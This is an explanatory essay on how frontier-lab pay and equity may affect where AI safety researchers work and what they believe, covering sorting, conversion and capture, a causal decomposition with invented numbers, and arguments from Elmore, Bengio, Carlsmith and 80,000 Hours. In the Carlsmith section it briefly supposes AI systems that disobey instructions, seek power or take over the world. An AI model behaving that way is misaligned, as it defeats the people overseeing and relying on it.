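# How Career Incentives Affect Where AI Safety Researchers Work and What They Believe

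## The two questions and why they are hard to separate

AI safety researchers work mainly on understanding or reducing the dangers of advanced AI systems. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look inside them to work out how they reach their answers, or try out ways of training them to behave as intended. Policy researchers study questions such as what governments should require of the companies that build these models. The dangers range from misuse, such as getting help with a cyberattack, to people losing control of systems more capable than themselves.

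Many safety researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the leading labs in a 2026 analysis of their job openings. Other safety researchers work at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a collection of papers on AI safety, includes work from Anthropic, Google Research, Meta, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the nonprofits Redwood Research and METR, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The field is small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Some also move between employers. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies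 accountable*, described leaving a frontier lab for METR, which evaluates how safe the companies' systems are.

Frontier labs pay far more than other employers do. The pay gap is the difference between what a researcher earns at a frontier lab and what the same person would earn elsewhere, including equity (shares or share options in the employer). The first question is whether pay changes where safety researchers work. The second is whether working at a lab changes what they believe about how dangerous AI is and what practices are acceptable for a lab. People disagree, for example, about whether it is acceptable to train a stronger model before anyone understands its risks.

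Answering either question requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. A researcher who leaves a university for a lab that pays much more might have moved without the raise. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists other attractions: stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure and strong collaborators. So even if a lab employs many well-paid former academics, that doesn't show that they moved because of the pay.

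How much pay influences where researchers work also affects how to interpret evidence about what they believe. If pay attracted people regardless of their opinions, those who joined an employer would have started with views similar to those of people who didn't, and a later gap would suggest that the job changed their views. But if people choose employers based on their opinions, the whole gap could have existed before they joined.

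### Sorting, conversion and capture

Suppose one new PhD graduate thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and joins a lab, while another thinks building frontier models is reckless and joins a nonprofit. Five years later, they disagree as much as they did before. This is sorting, where two groups differ in their views because people with different views chose different employers. With a few hundred such pairs, lab staff would seem much less worried than nonprofit staff, even though no job had changed anyone's mind.

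People can also choose where to work based on opinions about things other than risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warned that as labs draw professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. Someone who takes that worry seriously has a reason to stay outside the labs, however likely they think a catastrophe is. Beliefs about risk could also sort people in the opposite direction from the example. 80,000 Hours tells readers who want to reduce catastrophic risk that some lab roles are probably among the highest-impact jobs available, so the most worried people may be the ones who apply.

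Conversion is a change in a person's views caused by taking or holding the job. The change may be reasonable. Say a researcher arrives at a lab convinced that a certain method of monitoring models will fail once the models are strong enough. The lab gives her access to an unreleased model, she tests the method on it several hundred times, and the method works. She lowers her estimate of the risk, as an outsider with the same results would have done, and she would have raised it if the method had failed.

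Now suppose the results are mixed, and she holds share options that will be worth a lot if the next model comes out on schedule. She finds the reassuring half more convincing. At a university, she would have focused on the worrying half of the same data. She isn't lying, but if someone showed her that the options had swayed her judgment, she would want to reconsider. This is capture, meaning conversion that serves the employer's interest and that the person would not endorse if they saw its cause.

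80,000 Hours says colleagues might change your mind with good arguments, but some of the people it consulted warned of "changing your mind, not for reasons you would endorse", simply through colleagues' influence. Motivated reasoning (weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants) doesn't require a lab salary. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits to years of it in a career spent mostly at a university, where the reward was being able to continue work he loved.

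The word "capture" comes from the study of regulation. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, starts from a definition in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest. Applied to safety researchers, the term concerns a person's beliefs rather than a policy, and nobody at the employer need intend to influence them. Kwak's extension of the idea, cultural capture, is closer to the researchers' situation. Kwak argues that regulators lean towards the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He describes a 2010 visit by consumer-protection officials to a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

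Unlike a bank regulator, a safety researcher at a lab shares an employer with the people whose work she is meant to question. These pressures are therefore probably stronger for her, though that is an inference from a different profession. Kwak's warning about proof applies more directly. There are always several explanations for why someone holds a belief, and nonrational influences mostly promote beliefs that already have a plausible justification. Kwak concludes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture was the deciding factor.

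A researcher could try to check whether sorting explains her own beliefs. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen had picked Oxford on little more than a whim, so sorting can hardly explain his belief, and having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

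Vavova argues that such a discovery should lower a person's confidence to the extent that it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. To judge this independently, the person must set aside the belief in question and the arguments for it. In one of Vavova's thought experiments, experimenters secretly prime half the participants to read some data a certain way, then tell everyone what they did. A participant can't argue that she wasn't primed on the grounds that the data support her conclusion. By the same reasoning, a lab researcher can't use the arguments that reassured her to show that she hasn't been captured.

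But one important difference between her position and Cohen's is that a lab has evidence outsiders lack, such as results from unreleased models, whereas students at Oxford and Harvard had the same arguments. If she changes her mind after joining, she may therefore be responding correctly to the evidence.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Economists have a standard way to write down the problem. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke's textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, introduces it with an example about hospitals. In a 2005 American survey, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. It is more likely that people who go to hospital were less healthy to begin with than that hospitals made them ill.

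For safety researchers, let Y be a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Each person has two potential values of Y: Y₁ is the estimate they would give if they worked at a frontier lab, and Y₀ is the estimate they would give if they worked elsewhere. Let D be 1 for insiders (people at labs) and 0 for outsiders, and let E stand for an average over the group named after the bar. Nobody ever observes both Y₁ and Y₀ for the same person at the same time, but the averages obey an identity:

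> E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1] + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

The observed difference in views between insiders and outsiders equals the effect of the job on those who took it, plus the difference that would have existed anyway. The job's effect is conversion, which includes changes of view caused by good evidence and those caused by capture. The rest is sorting, also called selection bias.

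In an example with invented numbers, insiders put the chance of catastrophe at 10% on average and outsiders put it at 20%, so the gap is −10 percentage points. Before they joined, the insiders averaged 12%. If they would have stayed at 12% without the job, the job effect is 10 − 12 = −2 points. Sorting accounts for the other 12 − 20 = −8 points, or four fifths of the gap, which existed before the insiders started work.

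The "if" in that calculation matters because the 12% is what the insiders used to think, whereas the formula requires what they would think today had they never joined. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that outsiders averaged 15% back then and rose to 20% after a run of alarming news. If the same news would have moved the insiders by the same 5 points, they would now be at 17% without the job. The job effect becomes 10 − 17 = −7 and sorting shrinks to 17 − 20 = −3. So even researchers who question people before and after they join need a comparison group who never joined, and they have to assume that the two groups' views would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

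### Why one survey is not enough

A survey taken once yields only the 10% and the 20%. Every row of the following table, again invented, fits those two figures.

| Insiders' average if they had not taken the job | Effect of the job | Sorting | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | −10 | Calmer people joined; the job changed nothing on average |
| 12% | −2 | −8 | Calmer people joined and became slightly calmer |
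| 20% | −10 | 0 | Joiners were typical; the job made them calmer |
| 25% | −15 | +5 | More worried people joined; the job calmed them a great deal |
| 5% | +5 | −15 | Much calmer people joined; the job alarmed them |

No questionnaire can fill in the left-hand column, because that column describes something that did not happen. A larger sample doesn't help either. The hospital comparison covered almost 98,000 people and was still misleading. Asking insiders what they used to think is easy, but people's memories of their old opinions probably shift towards their current ones.

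If labs hired by lottery, the two groups would be alike on average before anyone started work, and the sorting term would be about zero. Since they don't, the next best method is to follow the same people over time. Frey and Meier (2003) did this for a very similar question: whether economics students are more selfish because selfish people choose economics (the selection hypothesis) or because the training makes them so (the indoctrination hypothesis). They observed the same students' behaviour repeatedly in a natural setting, so they could compare each student with that student's own past and remove the effect of whatever stays constant in a person. There is not yet a study like this of safety researchers who join a lab. Much of the evidence therefore comes from other professions, and how far it applies to safety researchers has to be argued case by case.

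Such a study would need to track people who quit, because sorting continues after hiring. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 LessWrong post, points out that employees who recognise a risk may leave on their own. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. If five insiders give estimates of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30%, their average is 10%. When the fifth resigns, the average drops to 5%, though nobody has changed their mind. If that person then joins a nonprofit, as Benton planned to, the outsiders' average goes up, and the outsiders now include someone whom a lab job may already have influenced.

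Even if someone overcame these problems and measured the job effect at exactly −2 points, they would not know what caused it. Alarming internal evidence could have contributed +3 and capture −5, or sound evidence could account for the full −2 with no capture. Separating these possibilities requires a different kind of test. One could show outsiders the same internal evidence and see whether their views change as much, or check whether insiders with more equity change their views more than colleagues with the same access but less equity.

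### Belief, statement and conduct

So far "views" has meant people's private beliefs. Their public statements and their conduct are separate, and each needs its own measurement. Anonymous surveys come closest to measuring private beliefs, while signed articles and interviews record public statements. Conduct includes which job a person takes, whether they approve a model's release, and whether they resign.

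Money can affect any one of these without affecting the others. A researcher may privately put the risk at 20% and keep quiet until her equity vests (becomes hers after a set time in the job). The equity has affected what she says but not what she believes, so it would be a mistake to count her as captured. Until May 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Such an agreement directly restricts statements but may have no effect on belief.

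Behaviour is an even worse guide to belief, because people with opposite opinions can act the same way. Some join labs because they think AI is fairly safe, others because they think it is so dangerous that labs need careful people. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from 2026, describes off-the-record conversations in which frontier lab researchers called this a scary time and expected mass job losses, yet kept building. Those conversations alone don't show whether the researchers had rationalised their choice, had decided the benefits were worth it, or thought leaving would make no difference.

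Views about acceptable practice add a further complication because they can differ or change while risk estimates stay the same. Two people can both put the risk at 10% and disagree about whether a lab should train its next model. A researcher's estimate could also stay at 20% through ten years at a lab while she gradually came to tolerate things she would have refused to do in her first month. A survey that measured only her risk estimate would miss this change.

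## The case that lab jobs capture the people who take them

Some people in AI safety think a lab job changes nearly everyone who takes one, including those who join to make the lab safer. One of them is Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a treaty to halt frontier AI development until it is safe. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), she told lab staff who hoped to influence their employers that they were deluded and should quit. "The influence goes entirely the other way," she wrote. She posted it on a forum for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good and that supplied many of the first AI safety researchers.

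Her reasoning is less absolute than her title. In 2016 she favoured getting safety-minded people into OpenAI, because newcomers could still shape the culture of a small company. She changed her mind around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and were racing each other. By then, she argued, one recruit among a thousand colleagues had no chance of steering a company with investors to satisfy. The ratio has since worsened. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026).

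### How the argument runs

Labs offer more money, status and computing power than a university or nonprofit can. That alone need not affect anyone's judgement, because a researcher who could comfortably leave risks little by disagreeing with her employer.

A lab job starts to capture a researcher when she comes to depend on it. In a made-up example, two lab researchers each take home $350,000 a year. One spends $90,000 and the other, who has a large mortgage, spends $300,000. A nonprofit offers both of them a job that pays $130,000 after tax. The first could accept and live as before, but the second would have to sell her house, so she has a much stronger motive to believe that the lab behaves well enough for her to stay. Jason, a commenter on Elmore's post who took no side on whether people should work at labs, suggested living well below a lab salary for this reason. But a researcher whose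 work requires a lab's unreleased models still depends on the lab however much she has saved, because she can't continue that work elsewhere.

A lab researcher's colleagues can also influence what she believes. Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that working long hours at a for-profit company, among people on similar pay, makes it hard to think clearly about safety. The evidence was thin. A lab researcher had offered to read Ellen's outline of the problem of controlling AI but never did, apparently for lack of time. But colleagues could instead strengthen someone's concern about safety. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so someone who joined in its first year would have worked among people worried about AI. Former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep that culture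 as it grew, although a spokesperson said it remains true to its vision. Ellen's argument about colleagues is therefore probably stronger for someone joining Anthropic now than for someone who joined in 2021.

Doubts then have unpleasant consequences. Suppose the researcher starts to think that her lab shouldn't train its next model. She can argue with the people who decide her projects, some of whom may be her friends, keep quiet and feel bad about it, or resign. It would be much easier to conclude that the worry was exaggerated. Jason advised researchers to keep enough of their social life outside the lab that losing the job wouldn't mean losing their friends.

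According to the argument, her judgement then moves without her noticing, which Elmore calls being "frogboiled", after the frog that fails to notice the water heating up. Jason thought two hypotheses lay behind this idea. The first is that people underestimate how far money, power and prestige will influence their beliefs, and the second is that they overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them. Jason added that influence given minus influence received must sum to zero across a group, so not everyone can be a net influencer. That is true, but most people in a group still can be. In a team of ten, nine people could each score +1 and the tenth −9, and the arithmetic doesn't show that the safety researcher would be the tenth.

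Jason's most useful suggestion was to commit publicly, before starting a lab job, to "red lines" that would make one leave. If a researcher writes down in her first week that she would quit over a certain practice, and two years later the lab does it and she hasn't left, she has evidence that she has changed, perhaps without noticing. She still has to work out whether she had good reasons for changing.

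Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, said the claim that labs inevitably corrupt people didn't match his impression of those who work there. Elmore had already said in the discussion that the real harm was silence. People hold back, she wrote, because they have signed non-disclosure agreements, want a lab to hire them one day, or defer to friends who work at one. Cotton-Barratt agreed that this could happen but thought the pressure was worse for people seeking jobs in AI policy. Someone can stay silent under this pressure without being captured.

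### Influence on people outside the labs

If Elmore is right about people who want a lab job, the labs also influence researchers they don't employ. In her interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she pointed out that many outside safety researchers depend on the companies even for access to the models they study.

Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, described how funding and status exert a similar pull. Coefficient Giving, by far the field's largest funder, has never directly funded advocacy for an AI pause, and its chief executive left to join Anthropic. Young researchers prize mentors who work at frontier labs, and Douglas had heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly as a fast track to a lab job. Much of this is Douglas's own impression. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry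 to Stop It*, extends the charge to the whole effective altruism movement.

If hoping for a lab job also changes people's views, comparing lab staff with outsiders would understate the labs' effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having a lab job lowers someone's estimate of the risk by 6 percentage points and hoping for one lowers it by 4. Comparing lab staff with hopeful applicants would show an effect of only 2 points.

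### Bengio's case

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create the deep learning methods behind today's AI models, drew on his own past in an essay addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe. He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find fixes in time. He couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. When ChatGPT came out, the discomfort of acting against his beliefs became too much, and he decided to devote himself to reducing the risks.

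In Bengio's account, attachment to his work was enough to bias him, and salary played no part. If he is right about himself, the problem extends beyond the labs. A professor can be just as attached to a line of research, and a nonprofit researcher whose grants and reputation depend on AI being dangerous has a reason not to look closely at reassuring evidence. Lab pay might add to the bias, but Bengio's experience can't show by how much.

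It's also hard to know how much of his old view was motivated reasoning. He is describing it from memory, after rejecting it. He says that he and many others in the field had assumed AI was much less advanced than ChatGPT showed it to be. Some of what he now regards as self-deception may have been an ordinary mistake, which he corrected when he saw better evidence.

Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay, and he grants that lab staff have vastly more information and resources than the public. But he asks those who truly prioritise safety to leave, because he thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. Benton gave a similar reason when he left Anthropic, saying that falling behind hurts a lab so much that every frontier lab underinvests in safety. Both could be right about the companies even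 if working there hadn't distorted any employee's judgement. Bengio also has an interest in persuading staff to leave, since he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design.

He quotes Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, on why colleagues stayed. Coxon describes people who accept the race as a fact and try to make their own work as safe as possible, while seeing a decent chance that everything spirals out of control. If that's accurate, these colleagues hadn't convinced themselves that AI was safe. The job may have changed what they were willing to take part in, or they may have accepted the race before they joined.

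### Pressure on the research itself

A lab's priorities could also shape its employees' research without changing their beliefs. One critic, whose advice to software engineers is never to join a frontier lab, thinks the pressure to build stronger models can distort what employees think and say, and distorts their choice of research even more. Labs immediately use safety work that also improves their products. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give answers they prefer, gave developers more control over what models say and also made chatbots marketable.

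To use invented numbers again, a lab might have ten safety projects, five of which help the product. It renews four of those five but only one of the others. A year later, four of the five remaining projects help the product, though no researcher has changed her mind. Researchers whose projects ended may have moved to ones that still had computing power.

According to the critic, a researcher who wanted to push back from inside a lab would have to win a position of influence, avoid being captured on the way up, move the whole organisation against its financial incentives, and survive the backlash. Whistleblowing would also be difficult, because labs are likely to keep the most sensitive information for senior staff. She would probably get only one chance, since her employer could move her away from sensitive work afterwards. And the danger may grow gradually, without ever producing a single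 piece of evidence that would convince outsiders. So she waits for a better moment, and observers can't tell whether she is waiting or has stopped worrying.

This argument assumes that the labs' safety research isn't on track to solve the hard problems. Someone who expects ordinary lab work to solve them would say the four surviving projects survived because they were useful. The critic's allies find this faith in lab work suspiciously convenient, since it lets people take exciting, well-paid jobs without guilt. But a nonprofit researcher could also find it convenient to believe that only nonprofits can solve these problems.

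### Three claims that evidence could settle

One claim is that high pay draws researchers to labs. Evidence for this would be researchers taking lab jobs they would have turned down at a lower salary, and high salaries alone don't show that. When a commenter asked Elmore why labs paid so well for people who, in her view, weren't really helping, another commenter suggested that these people might be helping to build profitable products without making the company any safer. That would explain why labs want to hire them but not why they take the jobs.

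Another claim is that having a stake in a question biases what people believe about it. Experiments on cognitive dissonance are relevant because they check whether people who act against their views then change them. Jason hypothesizes further that people fail to predict the change. One could test this by asking recruits, before they start, how much they expect the job to shift their risk estimates. If they predict 1 point, and two years later they have moved 6 points further than similar people who stayed outside the labs, they underestimated the job's influence. One would still have to find out how much of the shift came from evidence they saw at the lab.

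Some evidence counts against the claim that insiders play down risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon resigned, important colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed that the race between AI companies could end in disaster. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the lab leaders who now warn of disaster were giving the same warnings before they had companies. These leaders have a great deal of money at stake, so if a financial stake simply made people sound calmer, they should sound calmer now than they did then.

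Alexander was answering cynics who think the companies exaggerate the danger to boost their share prices. People therefore disagree about whether money leads insiders to understate the risk or overstate it. Both stories sound plausible, so plausibility is not a good way to choose between them.

People who believe in capture could reply that it changes what people find acceptable more than how much risk they see. This fits the facts better, since lab staff say the danger is grave and keep building. One could test it by asking people, before and after they join a lab, what would make them refuse to help train the next model. But the claim has to allow that some lab employees haven't been captured, or no answer they gave could count against it.

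### The moral claim

Elmore sometimes leaves no such room. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira, speaking of Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, the introduction to another interview with her, describes Carlsmith's announcement in November 2025 that he was moving to Anthropic. He wrote that the technology such companies are building has a significant probability of destroying humanity's entire future. Elmore called him a sellout and his explanation "grade A cope". But Carlsmith wasn't playing down the risk, so she must be objecting to what he decided to do about it.

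That objection is the moral one that people should not contribute to the labs at all. In her farewell to the effective altruists, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, Elmore told them to be ashamed of their complicity, including those who only stay on friendly terms with lab staff. Whether the moral claim is true does not depend on whether lab jobs change people's minds. A researcher can see the danger clearly and still do wrong by adding to it, and a researcher with a biased view of her employer might still do good by making its models safer.

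Who would take the job instead makes no difference if helping to build a potentially catastrophic technology is wrong in itself, but it matters a lot if the work is wrong because of its results. Jason asked Elmore whether the labs might get worse if less careful people took these jobs. She expected almost nothing to change inside the labs, and thought the safety movement would become clearer and more effective without its ties to them. 80,000 Hours also judges lab jobs largely by their results, but concludes that "it's complicated" and that the answer depends on the role and the company.

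## The case that joining a lab is a sound choice and that insiders keep their judgement

Joe Carlsmith, whom Elmore called a sellout, worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for almost seven years. He led the team that worked out what the organisation should believe about AI, and he wrote at length about how AI systems might seek power. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. In his announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he raises many of the critics' objections and explains that he is taking the job even though he concedes several of them.

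### Why Carlsmith went

Carlsmith thinks the job might be the best way for him to help. Anthropic writes a document describing how Claude should behave, which it calls a constitution and others call a model spec. Carlsmith thinks his background in philosophy suits him to working on it.

Carlsmith gives some weight to the objection that better instructions won't help with the AI systems that worry people most, which are the ones that disobey their instructions. The hard part, on this view, is building a system that complies with "do not take over the world", which anyone can write. But he thinks a model could also follow its instructions and still cause a catastrophe, just as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. A lot of behaviour may fall between obeying and disobeying, and the document also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

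He also wanted to learn the facts firsthand. He had written about frontier labs from a distance for years and was finishing a series of essays on how to make very capable AI safe. He hoped that working at a lab would show him what he had missed, and he expected to learn a great deal even if he didn't stay.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by another researcher who was about to join a lab's safety team, collects arguments on both sides. One argument for joining is that an outsider's finding makes a model safer only if someone at the lab reads it, finds it convincing and changes what they do. If each step happened half the time (an invented figure), one finding in eight would make a model safer. Inside the lab, a manager is responsible for moving the finding through these steps. But the researcher also notes that most promising approaches to AI safety began outside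 the labs, which adopted them later.

Carlsmith can improve a document without persuading Anthropic's leaders to leave the AI race, which partly answers Elmore's point that one recruit among a thousand can't change a company's direction.

### A high estimate of the risk

Carlsmith took the job at Anthropic even though he thinks there is a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself plays an important part in that. In his view, no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that somebody else would do so anyway.

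He defends Anthropic by arguing that a frontier lab can do some useful things better than others can. It can study the most capable models and publish the results, set good standards for the industry, and give credible warnings of danger. He thinks this outweighs Anthropic's contribution to the race, although he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that one has to consider what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

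Some of these benefits depend on Anthropic giving up money, and Carlsmith says he is wary of any argument that relies on the company doing good at a significant cost to its commercial success. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. His case for the company is therefore weaker than his case for working there, since he thinks a person can do good work at an organisation that does harm overall.

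His announcement can't show that insiders keep their judgement, because he wrote it before he started. But it is a dated record of his views, which anyone could later use to check whether they had changed.

### The distortions he expects

Before accepting, Carlsmith negotiated what he could publish. Anthropic must approve anything he writes specifically about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He also expects social pressure and lack of time to limit his writing, and says that being unable to write what he wants would be a strong reason to leave. He showed the announcement to Anthropic's communications staff before posting it, and it still contains his double-digit estimate. So he was able to publish severe criticism under this arrangement at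 least once, before he had begun work.

He also worries that Anthropic may be an echo chamber, since people easily absorb the views around them. To guard against this, he has already published his main views and aims to stay in touch with people who hold different ones. But he won't commit "to learning nothing that moves my worldview closer to that of other staff". He sees no strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions in advance.

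The defenders' best argument is probably that a researcher who promised never to move towards her colleagues' views would have to ignore her colleagues even when they were right, and would give up much of what she joined to learn.

Critics can reply that a person who reasons well can't confidently expect new evidence to reassure her. Suppose a recruit puts the risk at 20% before joining a lab, and thinks the lab's internal evidence is equally likely to move her to 12% or to 28%. Those average 20%, so her present estimate is consistent with what she expects to learn. If she were certain of ending up at 12%, she should already be at 12%. Yet *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* tells recruits to expect their views to move towards the typical view around them, perhaps without their noticing. If a recruit can predict a change in her views, either she should include it in her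 estimate today or it comes from something other than new evidence.

Carlsmith reasonably declined to rule out changing his mind, but he did not predict such a drift. Someone whose estimate of the risk has fallen from 20% to 12% will have trouble telling whether reassuring evidence or gradual pressure from her colleagues changed her mind.

Jason, the commenter on Elmore's post, wanted recruits to name red lines in advance for this reason. Carlsmith's red lines are mostly loose. He says he hopes to admit it and leave if he concludes that working at Anthropic is a mistake, but the job might have altered the judgement he would use to reach that conclusion. His condition about being able to publish is better, because outsiders can at least see whether he keeps publishing.

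### The argument about equity

Carlsmith planned to live so that he would be financially comfortable if he quit or if Anthropic's equity lost value. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader he calls Adam asked why he was comfortable taking equity at all. Someone who evaluates Claude's character might decide that further training or release is unsafe, and Adam thought it a basic precaution to make sure that this decision wouldn't cost them a huge sum.

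Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who holds equity, replied that the equity barely affected his decisions. His profile says that, as of October 2024, he worked on the team that does the first stage of training new models. He had thought about irrevocably committing all of his equity to donations, mainly so that Anthropic would have one employee who visibly lacked this bias. He said he didn't notice his own wealth influencing him when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. He added that if his equity drove his decisions, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes.

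Thomas had also made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity. But he pointed out that his colleagues hold far more equity than he does and want to fund similar causes. Someone who cares about those causes therefore benefits when Anthropic prospers, whether or not they own shares. Thomas estimated that without his own equity, he would still have 99% as much altruistic reason to want the company to succeed commercially.

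His argument that giving up his shares would change little is fair, but it doesn't make the conflict of interest any smaller. Giving to charity can even enlarge it, because the more an employee cares about the charities, the more the share price matters to her. According to Thomas, relatively early employees get a three-to-one match from Anthropic on donations of up to half their equity. If an employee with $1 million in shares pledges half, charities stand to receive $2 million and she keeps $500,000. If the shares then lose half their value and the match shrinks with them, she loses $250,000 and the charities lose $1 million.

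Thomas thought a person's social and professional surroundings distort their views far more than equity does. He guessed that even the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco matters at least ten times as much, though he offered no measurement. If he is right, critics who focus on equity are worrying about the wrong influence, but insiders' surroundings could still distort their judgement. Researchers at a nonprofit in the same city might share some of that bias, and comparing them with lab staff would not reveal the shared part.

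A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. Thomas agreed that outsiders could reasonably suspect such an effect. He listed other pressures on his thinking, including having a stable, high-status job and the appeal of inside knowledge, but remained sure that equity was a tiny part of the total pressure.

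The reader was right about introspection, but Thomas's actions are slightly better evidence. He once paid the state of Delaware $60 for a copy of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and put it online. After reading it, he publicly lowered his estimate of how much power Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has, which appoints some of the company's directors and is meant to provide oversight. He probably lost nothing by doing this, so it can't show what he would do with a fortune at stake, but he did publish an unwelcome conclusion about his employer.

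Another commenter accepted that friends and colleagues probably bias people more than equity does, but thought lab employees should still refuse equity and also have a plan for handling their colleagues' influence. That seems right, since equity can still bias people even if colleagues bias them more. The commenter thought people who are pessimistic about AI need such a plan too.

Someone else wondered whether a man whose judgement could be swayed by equity was right for the job. The reply was that the decisions would rarely look like a choice between money and human survival, that people can barely measure the risk, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are ambiguous.

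Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and could do harm in two ways. A financial stake might bias his beliefs, or he might see clearly what is best for the world and still want something else because it pays better. He thought refusing equity would go a long way towards removing both problems, although the fear of losing a cash salary can have similar effects. But he considered the sum too large to turn down casually. He might donate some of it, and he also mentioned using it for security, for funding his own projects, and perhaps for having children.

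Thomas decided to accept the equity for now and keep the question open. But when he returns to it, he may have more money at stake and will have spent longer among colleagues who kept their equity. Experiments on shareholding are better evidence of how much this matters than Thomas's confidence or his critics' suspicion.

### The mixed verdict of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours first published its review of lab jobs in June 2023 and substantially revised it in August 2024. A copy from September 2026 still lists those dates and has a few later additions, including a link to Carlsmith's announcement, but its list of leading companies is from the summer of 2024.

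The revision moved towards the critics' position on one point. The original version, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance among the advantages in its summary. The current summary omits this, and 80,000 Hours now tells readers that hoping to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI in spring 2024, citing a lack of support. The company had publicly promised their team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never delivered it.

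80,000 Hours still recommends some lab jobs, mainly in safety research, security and the policies that govern how a company releases its models. It advises people to avoid most other lab jobs unless they trust the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about helping the company succeed. It rejects the argument that taking a harmful job is excusable because somebody else would do it anyway, because the person who gets the offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries are a sign that labs are short of talent.

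It also warns about "golden handcuffs". Lab pay is high enough that some people find it hard to leave, and it often rewards staying, at least for the first few years. Suppose a researcher decides in June that she should resign, but $400,000 of her equity vests the following March. If she waits for it, the money has kept her at the lab for nine months without changing what she believes.

80,000 Hours is moderately worried that working at a lab will change people's beliefs. It doubts that they will completely reverse their views, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. But someone who joins thinking that a lab takes the danger too lightly may come to take it lightly too. It recommends keeping friends outside the company, so that you also talk to people whose incomes don't depend on its success. It also thinks these jobs suit people who are less sensitive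 than average to incentives and social pressure. That is sensible but hard to apply, because people who underestimate their own sensitivity will think the jobs suit them.

The review draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts, so it reports informed opinion and doesn't measure what happens to recruits. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This connection to Anthropic doesn't show that the advice is biased, and the advice is hardly flattering to the labs.

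### Where the two sides disagree

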